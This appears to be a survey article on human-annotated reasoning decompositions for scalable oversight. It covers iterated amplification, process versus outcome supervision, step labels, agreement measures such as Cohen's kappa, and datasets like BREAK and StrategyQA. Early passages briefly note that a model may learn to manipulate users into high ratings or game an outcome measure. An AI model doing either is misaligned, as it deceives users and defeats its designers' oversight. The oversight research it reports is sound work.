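# Human-annotated reasoning decompositions for scalable oversight

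## What reasoning decompositions are and how agreement on them is measured

A reasoning decomposition divides a problem, or a solution to one, into smaller steps that someone can answer or check one at a time. People have broken thousands of questions into simpler ones and marked hundreds of thousands of steps in model-written solutions as right or wrong. Developers train and test language models on this data. AI safety researchers also think that if people can judge the steps of work they cannot judge as a whole, they may be able to supervise AI systems on tasks that are too difficult for them.

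That goal is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. An older definition, from 2016, is about making good use of limited human oversight in training. Decomposition mostly helps overseers who lack the ability to supervise a task unaided, and it often takes more of their time because somebody has to look at every step. Scalable oversight is still largely a research programme, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

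### Judging the parts of what nobody can judge whole

Suppose an AI mediator reads the opinions of 1,000 people and drafts a statement on behalf of the group. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) uses this case to show that the oversight problem already exists. The statement may rest partly on opinions that nobody held, and to rule that out, a person would have to read all 1,000. But almost anyone could compare one sentence of the statement with the few opinions it is supposed to be based on.

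Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this idea into a training method called iterated amplification. It is meant for tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy, where a person can neither show the model what to do nor tell whether it has done well. Developers usually train models for such tasks on something measurable that tends to correlate with the real goal, but a model that maximises user-reported satisfaction, for instance, may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

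Iterated amplification starts with a person, H, who receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it. A copy of the model, X, answers the subquestion. H reads the answer and writes another subquestion, and after a fixed number of rounds H puts together an answer to the original question. X then trains to predict, in one go, the answer that H and the copies of X reached together. At first X's answers are noise, so H does all the work and X learns only what H can answer unaided. Once X has learned that much, H can hand it the easy parts of slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those too. (Human time is scarce, so a second model learns to imitate H's choice of subquestions and way of combining the answers, and generates most of the training data in H's place.)

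In one of the five test tasks, for example, X sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to say where a given item ends up after many shuffles. To find where it lands after twenty, H asks where it lands after ten, and then where an item starting from that position lands after ten more, so no single question requires following all twenty. On tasks like this, iterated amplification learned almost as fast as ordinary training on the true answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to decompose questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of questions with their answers.

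A hand-coded algorithm played H in place of a human, and Christiano and colleagues state explicitly that the experiments shed no light on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. Their key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of X does better than one copy alone. Even a 10% improvement would give X something to learn from, but argument alone cannot establish that there is one. In their sketch of a realistic case, H compares two designs for a city's transit system by asking about usefulness, cost and risks, and each question splits further into routes, forecasts and maintenance bills. H then has to weigh the answers, which takes value judgements as well as facts. Datasets of human decompositions are the obvious place to check whether people can write decompositions like this and whether two people would write the same one.

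Ought, a non-profit research group, worked on the human half of the idea under the name factored cognition, and later ran experiments on it with human participants. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but runs so fast that the person sees its answer at once. Each copy has 100 assistants too, and so on down. The question is what such a tree of people could work out if none of them sees more than a small piece of the problem. Ought also had a practical reason to care about data. A model can learn to deliberate only from examples of deliberation, and the only concrete way Ought knew to get them was to record people thinking by means of explicit actions in narrow contexts.

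### Process and outcome

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (April 2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought recast the idea as a choice about how to train AI systems in general. They contrast systems built from task decompositions that people understand, where the reasoning steps are supervised, with systems optimised end to end, where the final result is supervised. Their running example is a person who wonders whether to take iron supplements. A sensible process is to pin down the question, search for studies, check whether each one is a randomised trial on similar people with a low risk of bias, discard those that fail, and summarise the rest. Any trust the conclusion deserves comes from the soundness of these steps, since nobody has a record of how hundreds of similar conclusions turned out.

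Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for supervising process rather than outcomes. The tasks where good reasoning matters most, such as policy and forecasts over decades, yield outcome data too late or never. A capable enough system trained on an outcome measure will also eventually find ways to score well on it without doing what its designers wanted. But they acknowledged that computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems and moved to end-to-end ones, which did much better. Developers can nearly always improve a decomposed system on any single metric by training its components jointly, but the components then no longer mean anything on their own. In 2022 they thought it was unclear which tasks would end up being supervised by process and which by outcomes.

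The terms soon took on a narrower meaning in machine learning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) uses outcome supervision to mean feedback on only a model's final answer, and process supervision to mean feedback on each step of its chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) uses the terms the same way, and this is the sense that matters for step-labelled data. Both teams used the labels to train verifiers, models that judge whether a solution or a step is correct. A verifier that scores every step is called a process reward model. The broader sense of process supervision is still used, and according to *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision*, people now also call it MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

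Steps are worth checking even when the final answer is checkable, because a right answer does not show that the reasoning was right. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, cite figures from the ProcessBench benchmark: among model solutions that reached the right answer, the share containing an invalid step rose to 51.8% on olympiad-level problems. This is usually called a trace error. Mathematics is also the most favourable setting for step labels. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the results in favour of process supervision come from settings where each step has a locally checkable answer, which open-ended work by AI agents often lacks.

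### Questions that people write, steps that people label

Two quite different human products go under the heading of reasoning decompositions, and a single word problem can show both. It comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. Julia's boat is leaking as she rows for shore. Every ten feet of rowing lets in two litres. She covers twenty feet in sixteen seconds, and has 64 seconds to go. How much water is in the boat when she lands? (Sixteen litres.)

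Someone who writes a question decomposition produces a list of simpler questions whose answers together answer the original one:

1. How many feet does Julia row in a second? (1.25)
2. How many feet does she row in 64 seconds? (80)
3. How much water comes in over that distance? (16 litres)

Another writer might notice that 64 seconds is four stretches of 16 seconds, and that four litres flow in during each. That gives two questions instead of three, and neither is about speed. Both lists are fine, but they differ in route and in granularity, which is how finely they divide the problem.

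A step label, by contrast, is a person's judgement of a step that a model has already written. Uesato and colleagues print a solution to the boat problem by one of their models, with an annotator's mark on it. In shortened form:

| Step | The model's solution | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Julia rows 20 feet in 16 seconds | correct |
| 2 | That is 1.25 feet per second | correct |
| 3 | The shore is 64 seconds away | correct |
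| 4 | So the distance is 80 feet | correct |
| 5 | The boat takes in 2 litres per 10 feet | correct |
| 6 | So it takes in 0.2 litres per 10 feet | **first error** |
| 7 | That is 0.2 litres per second | incorrect |
| 8 | Over 80 feet, that makes 1.6 litres | incorrect |
| 9 | So the boat has taken in 1.6 litres | incorrect |
| 10 | Final answer: 16 | incorrect |

The annotator made one mark, at step 6. This is a first-error label, which marks the earliest wrong step or records that there is none. The other entries follow from a rule that Uesato and colleagues applied to their training data, which counts everything before the first major mistake as correct and everything from there on as incorrect. Each label therefore describes whether the reasoning *up to that step* is sound, not whether the line itself is true. That is why step 10 is labeled "incorrect" even though 16 is the right answer.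 A check on outcomes alone would have passed this solution.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used three labels. Under their instructions, a step is negative if it is wrong or unreasonable, positive only if it is correct and moves the solution forward, and neutral if it is correct but makes no progress. Step 3 above might well be neutral.

Developers can use either product as an intermediate target, set by people, for training or checking a model's reasoning. The writer of a decomposition chooses a route in advance, whereas a labeller has to judge whatever route the model took. Uesato and colleagues showed their annotators a reference solution, while Lightman and colleagues showed theirs only the final answer, to avoid biasing them towards one path. Early on, Uesato and colleagues also tried having annotators write a corrected version of the faulty step, but found the task hard to explain.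 Some corrections stuck too closely to the reference solution when the model had been following a different, valid approach. There was also no easy way to compute whether two annotators agreed, since two people can fix a step in different words.

### Three things "reliable" can mean

People who call data like these reliable may mean that annotators agree with one another, that the labels are true, or that correct steps guarantee a correct whole. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one can be very weak evidence for the others.

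Annotators can agree and still be wrong if they make the same mistake or interpret the instructions in the same unintended way. In a solution about counting sea creatures that Uesato and colleagues print, an annotator marked an error because there was a blank line before the final answer. The researchers would have called the solution correct, but two annotators who both objected to blank lines would have agreed perfectly.

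To speak of truth at all one needs a standard, and in practice that is a gold label, the label treated as true in training or testing, usually set by experts or by consensus. It also matters what the label is supposed to be true *of*. Lee and Hockenmaier found four different properties behind judgements that a step is good:

- Groundedness: the step fits the facts in the question or the supplied documents. (Lee and Hockenmaier call this factuality in the version they published that November.)
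- Validity: the step contains no error and follows from what came before.
- Coherence: the earlier steps have prepared the ground for it. "Next, we add 42 to 16" fails if nobody has said where the 42 came from.
- Utility: the step helps to reach the right answer.

A reasoning step can be valid without helping to solve the problem, or invalid and still lead to the right answer. Two annotators judging different properties can therefore disagree and both be right, and an OpenAI "positive" label combines at least validity and utility. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends mechanical checks, such as redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, over judgments of plausibility wherever such checks exist. For harder material, Bowman and colleagues propose having non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, without expert help, and having experts evaluate the non-experts'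 performance only at the end.

Even that requires experts who agree. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that the designers of the main oversight protocols assumed that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. On research questions, some subtasks will themselves be matters of judgement, such as how much an experiment bears on a model's safety. Decomposition still helps, they argue, as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is the case.

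In GSM8K, correct steps guarantee a correct answer because the final answer is itself the last step. Most work outside mathematics has no such guarantee. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each giving some evidence that a new AI system is safe. Treated as independent, the papers make a strong case together, but the case is much weaker if all ten rest on the same unproven assumption about how models behave. A reviewer could then correctly approve every paper and still end up badly overconfident. Labels on individual papers would not show this mistake, because it lies in how the evidence is combined.

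A related failure occurs when checks cover too little of a plan. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, studied plans that chain together software tools for disaster response. A plan can connect every tool to an input of the permitted kind and still feed the wrong image into a landslide-detection step. The researchers audited 60 cases in which a plan that passed the structural checks had beaten a correct plan in a vote among candidate plans. In 57 of these cases, the winning plan had substantive errors in the choice of tools or the flow of information.

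If an annotator judges each step correctly 95% of the time and errors are independent, they will judge every step of a ten-step solution correctly only about 60% of the time.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Inter-annotator agreement is how often people who label the same item independently give the same label. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they match, but this can be high by chance when one label is much more common than the others. If nearly all solutions are correct, two raters who pass nearly everything will nearly always agree, even if neither can spot a mistake.

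Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matches, and p_e is the share expected by chance if each rater kept their own overall rate for each label but assigned labels at random. Multiplying the two raters' rates for each label and adding the products gives p_e. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Say two raters each check the same 100 solutions:

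| | Rater B passes | Rater B flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rater A passes | 85 | 6 |
| Rater A flags | 6 | 3 |

They match on 88, so p_o is 0.88. Each of them passes 91 and flags 9, so p_e is 0.91 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.836. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), which is about 0.27. (If the twelve splits all go the same way, with one rater always the stricter, it comes to about 0.30.)

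The low kappa reflects a real disagreement about which solutions to flag, which matters to anyone trying to catch errors. The two raters flagged fifteen solutions between them but agreed on only three. If they had both passed 44 solutions, both flagged another 44 and split on the same twelve, agreement would still be 88%, but kappa would be 0.76.

At DeepMind, Uesato and colleagues had annotators look for the first wrong step in solutions to problems that the model usually got wrong, and measured 92% agreement and a kappa of 0.915. When annotators judged whether solutions with right answers were sound throughout, agreement was 87% but kappa was only 0.34. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement on the second task, but only a few per cent on the first, where the error could be at any of several steps. The researchers' explanation is that a wrong answer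 usually comes from a fairly clear mistake, while a flaw in a solution that reaches the right answer can be subtle.

That matters for oversight because step labels are supposed to find subtle flaws behind right answers. The same paper reports a trace error rate of 3.4% for its best model, averaged over two raters. The rate is 6.8% if a solution counts as flawed when either rater flagged it and 0.0% if both had to flag it, so the two raters never flagged the same solution from that model.

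Fleiss' kappa extends the correction for chance to more than two raters, who need not be the same people for every item. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels and can count a small difference on a graded scale as less disagreement than a large one.

None of these measures shows why people disagree. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* that a low score can come from either a subjective task or unclear instructions. Researchers also can't apply these measures directly to decompositions that people write. Before counting matches between two lists of sub-questions, they have to decide when two sub-questions are the same, and the agreement figure will depend on that decision.

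### What papers offer as evidence of quality

Many papers give no agreement figure. Mei and colleagues read 284 recent papers in which people evaluated long machine-written texts, a neighbouring field with similar practices. Only about half of the papers with more than one annotator reported agreement. Papers on reasoning data contain five main kinds of assurance.

In blind double labelling, two people label the same item without seeing each other's labels. Uesato and colleagues did this for 20% of their training problems and for all the solutions they used in evaluation.

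In expert review, someone more qualified checks the labels and corrects them. This may well make the labels more accurate. But reviewers usually start from the existing label, and they may leave it unchanged because they think it is right or only because they find it acceptable.

An entrance test admits only annotators who match gold labels on a set of trial items. Lightman and colleagues gave candidates 30 questions and required at least 75% agreement with the researchers' labels. DeepMind required candidates to get at least three of four solutions right, and 21 of 91 passed. Passing such a test shows that annotators can follow the researchers' standard on the test items, but not how closely two of them would agree on an unclear case. The DeepMind items were probably clearer than average, because three of the researchers had all picked the same first mistake in each one.

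Some teams have annotators discuss an item until they reach consensus, so agreement on the final labels is 100% by construction. How often the annotators disagreed before the discussion would be more informative.

In the fifth procedure, a model drafts the labels and people confirm them. This is cheap, but the resulting agreement is the hardest to interpret. Properly checking a proposed label takes about as much work as producing one, while accepting it takes a click. If two people both accept the draft, each has agreed with the model, which is weak evidence of what either would have written without the draft.

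Only blind double labelling measures independent agreement, because the two labels share only the item and the instructions. In the other procedures, the labels are also linked by an earlier label, an answer key, a conversation or a draft. Those procedures can still improve the data, and a dataset that experts have corrected may be more accurate than one that two novices labelled separately with a high kappa.

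Even an agreement figure from double labelling depends on which annotators are kept. Uesato and colleagues dropped 4 of their 21 annotators, and with them about a fifth of the training labels, because those four matched the others less than 75% of the time on the shared problems. They then computed the 92% agreement figure on those same problems. They say this biases the figure upwards, but only slightly, because most annotators were either clearly good or clearly bad.

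## Breaking questions into explicit operations: the BREAK dataset

People wrote the subquestions in BREAK, a dataset from 2020, whereas an algorithm wrote them in the experiments on iterated amplification. BREAK provides fairly encouraging evidence that people can decompose questions correctly, at least short factual ones, but almost no evidence about whether two people would decompose a question the same way.

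For *BREAK It Down*, Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020) paid crowd workers to rewrite each question in a sample from ten existing question-answering datasets as an ordered list of simple steps. About 14,000 of the decompositions are for questions put to a database ("How many transactions correspond to each invoice number?"), 27,000 for questions about images and 43,000 for questions about text.

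BREAK contains 83,978 decompositions, though this total is usually reported as the number of questions. The dataset's download page, *Break* (2020), lists 60,150 standard decompositions and 23,828 coarser ones. About 13,000 questions from two of the text datasets seem to have one of each, which leaves roughly 71,000 distinct questions.

### Thirteen operators

The steps follow a notation called Question Decomposition Meaning Representation (QDMR). Wolfson and colleagues modelled it on SQL, the standard language for querying databases, but its steps are English phrases. Each step performs one of 13 operations. A step can use the results of earlier steps only, and refers to them by number, so "#2" means the result of step 2. The last step returns the answer.

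The table gives each operator with an example from the paper and the share of standard decompositions that contain it.

| Operator | What the step returns | Example | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Select | a set of things | Return touchdowns | 100% |
| Project | something related to the members of a set | Return the head coach of #1 | 69.0% |
| Filter | the members that meet a condition | Return #1 from Toronto | 53.2% |
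| Aggregate | a count, sum, average, maximum or minimum | Return the number of #1 | 38.1% |
| Boolean | yes or no | Return if #3 is the same as #4 | 30.0% |
| Comparative | the members whose number passes a threshold | Return #1 where #3 is more than 500 | 17.0% |
| Group | one number for each member | Return the number of #2 for each #1 | 9.7% |
| Superlative | the member with the highest or lowest number | Return #2 where #3 is highest | 6.3% |
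| Union | two results together | Return #1, #2 | 5.5% |
| Arithmetic | a sum, difference, product or quotient | Return the difference of #3 and #4 | 5.4% |
| Discard | one set without the members of another | Return #1 besides #2 | 3.2% |
| Intersection | things related to members of both sets | Return parties in both #2 and #3 | 2.7% |
| Sort | a set in order | Return #2 sorted by #3 | 0.9% |

(The released files also have a fourteenth tag, "comparison", apparently for steps that pick the lower or higher of two results.)

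Take the request "Return the keywords which have been contained by more than 100 ACL papers", where ACL is a computational linguistics conference. In QDMR it could become:

1. Return ACL papers (select)
2. Return keywords of #1 (project)
3. Return the number of #1 for each #2 (group)
4. Return #2 where #3 is more than 100 (comparative)

Write S₁ for the set of ACL papers. Step 2 collects S₂, every keyword that appears on at least one of them. For each keyword k in S₂, let V(k) be the papers in S₁ that carry it. Step 3 counts the papers in each V(k), and step 4 keeps the keywords with a large enough count:

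S₄ = {k ∈ S₂ : |V(k)| > 100}

The counts from step 3 are useful only if we know which keyword each one belongs to. QDMR has no separate notation for this, so whoever executes the steps has to work it out by following the references back to step 2, which gets the keywords from the papers.

We can turn the list into a graph by drawing an arrow from each step to every later step that refers to it. Here, step 1 feeds steps 2 and 3, step 2 feeds steps 3 and 4, and step 3 feeds step 4. The graph can branch and rejoin but never loop, because each step can refer only to earlier steps. It also shows what a checker needs to judge a step. For example, checking the counts in step 3 requires both the keywords and the papers.

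The steps don't specify where the information comes from. The Allen Institute for AI's *Break*, an introduction to the dataset, uses the example of a request for the political parties of the most densely populated country. A database could supply the country, and a model that reads text could then find its parties. Formally, QDMR assumes an ideal knowledge base that contains every entity and relation in the question. Because no such knowledge base exists, a correct decomposition is a plan that would work if each step had a correct answer.

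Most standard decompositions have three to six steps. The coarser kind, which Wolfson and colleagues call high-level, merges some of these steps, and about 60% of high-level decompositions have only one or two. For example, "The actress that played Pearl Gallagher on the TV sitcom Different Strokes" is a single step in the high-level version, while the standard version would select actresses and then filter twice. Wolfson and colleagues merged steps partly because of the weaknesses of reading models at the time. Long phrases in these questions often match long phrases in the source text, and a model that had to handle each fragment separately would have had more chances to go wrong.

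### How the annotators worked

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw one question at a time, without its answer or any accompanying picture, table or passage. In writing their steps, they could use only words from the question, inflected forms of those words, 66 function words such as "if" and "for each", and references to earlier steps.

The annotators earned $0.40 per question, or $12 an hour on average, which works out at two minutes per decomposition. At that rate, the whole dataset would have cost about $34,000 in wages.

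To qualify, a worker had to study the instructions and decompose ten questions that together required every operator. The 64 workers who got at least eight right wrote the entire dataset, averaging about 1,300 decompositions each. Experts reviewed more than 9,000 decompositions during annotation, roughly one in nine, and only workers whose decompositions were correct at least 90% of the time could continue.

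The closed vocabulary made the steps uniform enough for software to read, but it also limited what a decomposition could contain. In Ought's example of somebody wondering whether to take iron supplements, the useful steps are to search for studies and check whether each was a randomised trial. A BREAK worker could not have written those steps, because "studies" and "randomised" do not appear in the question. BREAK decompositions spell out what a question asks but contain very little knowledge of how to investigate it. That knowledge is a large part of what an overseer would have to supply on the hard tasks that scalable oversight is meant for.

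### What the quality figures measure

Wolfson and colleagues had 500 randomly chosen decompositions reviewed by the experts who had prepared the annotation guidelines. The experts judged 93.8% correct and fully decomposed, and another 3.6% correct but not split as far as they could be, for a reported total of 97.4% correct. They judged the remaining 13 decompositions wrong.

Superlatives caused some trouble. For a question about the colour of the biggest sphere in a picture, one worker wrote a step that returned the sphere "that is the biggest". The experts accepted it as correct, but a full decomposition would first have returned the size of each sphere and then picked the largest.

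One real error involves a question about private institutions founded after 1990. The worker correctly found the institutions founded after 1990 and the private ones, but then joined the two sets with a union, which returns every institution that meets either condition. The other steps, including the later ones that look up names and locations, are fine, and a reviewer who saw any of them in isolation would have passed it.

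The 97.4% figure comes from experts who reviewed finished decompositions. The experts would rightly accept a decomposition that took an unusual route, so the figure doesn't show how many different routes workers took. It also depends on the experts' reading of the steps, since nobody executed them against a source and compared the result with a known answer.

A second check in the paper, called annotation consistency, tests how well the steps follow the notation, not whether annotators agree with each other. Wolfson and colleagues wrote a program that matches each step against a set of templates to identify its operator and inputs, so that "return number of #2" becomes a count applied to the result of step 2. The program could convert every step in 99.5% of the standard decompositions. In a sample of 350 of the resulting formulas, 93.1% were fully accurate. This shows that workers kept to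 the notation well enough for simple rules to parse it, which is useful to anyone who wants to convert questions into database queries cheaply.

The check of the formulas adds little to the evidence that the decompositions are right. The errors in the formulas came from decompositions that were wrong or not fully split, the same defects the experts had counted in the other sample, so it makes sense that the two results, 93.1% and 93.8%, are close.

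Wolfson and colleagues report no blind double annotation. As far as the paper shows, only one worker wrote each decomposition, so nobody can calculate a kappa for BREAK or say how often two workers would have chosen the same operators or number of steps. The restricted vocabulary probably made the workers' wording more alike, but they could still break a question into different steps, and the paper gives two different decompositions of one question about flights. Wolfson and colleagues also don't report how often two experts agreed in their judgment of a decomposition.

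### The HotpotQA experiment

Wolfson and colleagues also tested whether the decompositions helped a system answer questions. They used 2,765 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions usually require facts from two Wikipedia articles. The system had to find the right Wikipedia paragraphs on its own and then extract the answer.

The baseline searched with the whole question and gave the paragraphs it found to a reader built on BERT, a language model from 2018. A second system followed the decomposition, searching and answering at each step and inserting each answer into the next step. A third used the steps only for searching. It gave the baseline's reader the original question and the paragraphs that the second system had found.

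| System | Source of the steps | Found both needed paragraphs | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | none | 46.3% | 43.3 |
| Answers step by step | people | 59.2% | 44.6 |
| Answers step by step | trained model | 52.5% | 37.7 |
| Steps for search only | people | 59.2% | **52.4** |
| Steps for search only | trained model | 52.5% | **49.3** |
| Steps for search only | grammatical rules | 40.3% | 42.6 |
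| One search per noun phrase | none | 40.8% | 41.2 |

F1 here measures the word overlap between the system's answer and the correct answer, from 0 to 100. Human decompositions raised it from 43.3 to 52.4. The reader was the same in both cases, so the gain came from finding better paragraphs. In the last two rows, neither running several searches nor splitting the question by simple rules helped, so these simpler explanations don't account for the gain.

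Answering step by step barely beat the baseline, even with human decompositions. This was partly because the system could not carry out some operators, including the yes-or-no steps that about 9% of the questions needed. Its reader had also been trained only on simple questions from another dataset, while the baseline's had been trained on HotpotQA. But on questions where one fact leads to the next, the system had an F1 of 41.9, against 31.0 for the baseline.

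The model that predicted decompositions was trained on BREAK. Wolfson and colleagues read 100 of its decompositions and found only 54 correct, most of which differed from the human version but meant the same thing. For example, to count the objects in a picture that are not cylinders, the human version removed the cylinders and counted the rest, while the model's counted everything and subtracted the number of cylinders. Even so, the model's decompositions produced about two thirds of the F1 gain that human ones did. A wrong decomposition can evidently still contain good search terms, so the F1 gain is a rather loose test of whether a decomposition is right.

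These results are for 2020 systems. *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) tested BREAK's decompositions for HotpotQA and for DROP, a dataset of questions that need counting or arithmetic over a passage. The decompositions raised scores by several points when models had little or no training data for the task. Once a model had seen a few hundred examples, they stopped helping and sometimes lowered scores. The paper also notes that BREAK has correct answers only for whole questions, not for the intermediate steps, which matters to anyone who wants to use it to check reasoning.

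### Models that write their own decompositions

A model trained on human decompositions learns patterns specific to its training data. In *Generating Complex Question Decompositions in the Face of Distribution Shifts*, Han and Gardent (2025) report that such models still outperformed prompted language models at decomposing questions, but their advantage collapsed on questions from unfamiliar domains.

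Prompted models can nevertheless write usable decompositions. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including BREAK's lead author, had the open model Qwen2.5-72B decompose 120 questions from six datasets and judged 103 of the decompositions (86%) valid. The questions and the standard differ from those of 2020, so the 86% can't be compared directly with the old model's 54% or the crowd workers' 97.4%. But Qwen2.5-72B had no special training for the task, and it was already well behind the best models when they tested it.

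Human work has accordingly shifted from writing decompositions to checking them. *Panini* (2026) used GPT-5 to decompose questions from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions chained together from simpler ones, as training data for two small models. People then removed whatever was wrong, redundant or split too finely, which left 1,780 examples. Madhwal and colleagues prepared the reference decompositions for their main experiments similarly, with a model drafting or translating each one and a person verifying it. *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) describes a search system with no human step, in which a prompted model writes the sub-questions as it goes and determines how many it needs.

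BREAK also serves as training material. *Problem-Solving Logic Guided Curriculum In-Context Learning for LLMs Complex Reasoning* (2025) describes an instruction set, built from BREAK, for analysing the logic needed to solve a problem.

### Do current models need the steps?

Madhwal and colleagues tested nine models on 1,433 questions, which the models had to answer from memory. Each model answered every question in three ways: directly, with the full list of checked sub-questions provided, and one sub-question at a time without seeing the original question.

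The steps helped weaker models a great deal on some datasets. Qwen2.5-72B went from 32% to 59% on Bamboogle when given the list of steps. GPT-5.1, a leading model in late 2025, gained almost nothing. On HotpotQA it scored 73.7% answering directly, 72.5% with the list and 70.7% answering one sub-question at a time. On MuSiQue, answering the sub-questions separately lowered its score by nearly eight points.

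Steps can do harm by committing a model to an early mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly when asked directly for the birth date of the artist who painted the cover of *The Savage Frontier*. When given the steps, it first named the wrong artist and then gave that man's birth date.

Decomposition still helps in some settings. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that explicit sub-questions bring substantial gains over asking the model to reason step by step on two-step questions in several languages. But for a strong model answering ordinary factual questions in English, a human decomposition no longer seems to add much, and models newer than GPT-5.1 presumably benefit even less.

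Decompositions may still help make training data for questions a model can't yet answer. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, had models answer the parts of a problem, combined the answers by a rule, and trained the models on the result, much as in iterated amplification. On programming and multi-step questions, the combined answers were more accurate than the models' direct answers. But the method depends heavily on how reliably the models answer the parts. In a route-finding task, a model that solved single rooms 99.4% of the time reached 81% on routes through 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% on single rooms reached only 19%.

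The final answer could also be wrong when every part was correct. One of their rules adds long numbers by adding blocks of digits separately and writing the sums side by side. For 1160 + 2245, the block sums are 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105. Both are correct, but the rule produces 33105 instead of 3405 because it doesn't carry the 1 from 105 into the left block.

### Comparing the direct answer with the decomposed one

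A decomposition gives a model a second way to reach an answer, and if the two answers disagree, at least one is wrong. Madhwal and colleagues used this disagreement to decide when a model should decline to answer. On HotpotQA, this test separated GPT-5.1's wrong answers from its right ones better than asking the model whether it was sure (0.79 against 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On CRAG, another set of factual questions, asking was better (0.74 against 0.67), because GPT-5.1 often made the same mistake both ways. The test is also better at detecting errors than correcting them. When GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a different answer with the decomposition than without it, both answers were wrong about two thirds of the time.

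In *Operadic consistency*, Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026) ran a similar comparison on twelve models, using BREAK's two-step decompositions for HotpotQA and DROP. Models whose two answers agreed more often were also more accurate, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.94 on the four datasets. On the two BREAK datasets, however, sampling ten chains of thought and checking how often their answers matched ranked the models about as well, without any decomposition. But on all four datasets, the human steps helped predict which individual answers were right, even after Bottman and colleagues accounted for agreement among the samples.

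For five reasoning models, Bottman and colleagues had another model extract two steps from each chain of thought instead of using human decompositions. This still improved predictions of which answers were right, though by less.

Some false alarms came from flaws in the decompositions. One MuSiQue question is about which mythology includes the birthplace of the sculptor Eutychides. In its official decomposition, the first sub-question is about the city, and the second, with the city filled in, is "What is Sicyon a part of?", which omits the word "mythology". The model correctly answered "Greek mythology" when asked the original question directly. When given the second sub-question, it answered "Corinthia", the region around Sicyon, which is a valid answer to that sub-question as written.

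## Annotating hidden steps, chained questions and proof trees

The question about Eutychides comes from MuSiQue, which started with short questions and paid people to join them into longer ones, so the steps existed before the question did. BREAK's workers instead took a finished question and restated it as steps, using almost only the question's own words. Four other datasets use other methods. The methods differ mainly in how much they leave for the annotator to decide.

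| Dataset | Questions | What annotators started from | What they wrote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StrategyQA | 2,780 | a question, its answer and some relevant facts | steps, with evidence for each |
| R4C | 4,588 | a question and articles with key sentences highlighted | the facts behind the answer, three versions per question |
| EntailmentBank | 1,840 | a question, its answer and a pool of likely facts | a tree of inferences |
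| MuSiQue | 24,814 | short questions with their answers, already linked | one long question |
| MoNaCo | 1,315 | a question and a fixed set of operations | steps, then an answer to each |

### Steps that the question leaves out

"Did Aristotle use a laptop?" is easy to answer once you think to compare two dates, but the question doesn't mention dates. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) collected yes-or-no questions of this kind for StrategyQA in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*. Their rule of thumb is that BREAK's restricted vocabulary isn't enough to decompose such a question, because the annotator has to add new content words.

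One worker received a Wikipedia term such as "silk" and a required answer, yes or no, and wrote a question along with the facts that settle it. Software rejected questions that language models of the time found too easy, which was more than half of them. A second worker wrote the steps and named the Wikipedia page where each answer was likely to be. Three more workers then searched Wikipedia for paragraphs that answered each step. For "Can a microwave melt a Toyota Prius battery?", the steps are:

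1. What kind of battery does a Toyota Prius use?
2. What type of material is it made of?
3. What is the melting point of that material?
4. Can a microwave's temperature reach that point?

The second worker also saw the question writer's facts. Geva and colleagues provided these because the strategy isn't always obvious. Without guidance, a worker might write steps that list every item Aristotle used and then check the list for a laptop. Those steps would work with the ideal knowledge base that BREAK's notation assumes, but nobody can actually list everything Aristotle used.

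Geva and colleagues had two workers decompose each of 50 questions to find out whether they would choose the same strategy. The last steps gave the same answer in all 50 pairs, and 44 pairs (88%) followed the same reasoning path. In five of the other pairs the reasoning differed, and in one a worker had kept to the wording of the question. BREAK lacks this kind of double annotation. The agreement rate is high, though with only 50 pairs the true figure could be anywhere from about 76% to 94%. But if the workers followed the normal procedure, both had read the same facts before they started. In that case, the result shows that two people given the same hint usually turn it into the same steps, which is much easier than thinking of the same strategy independently.

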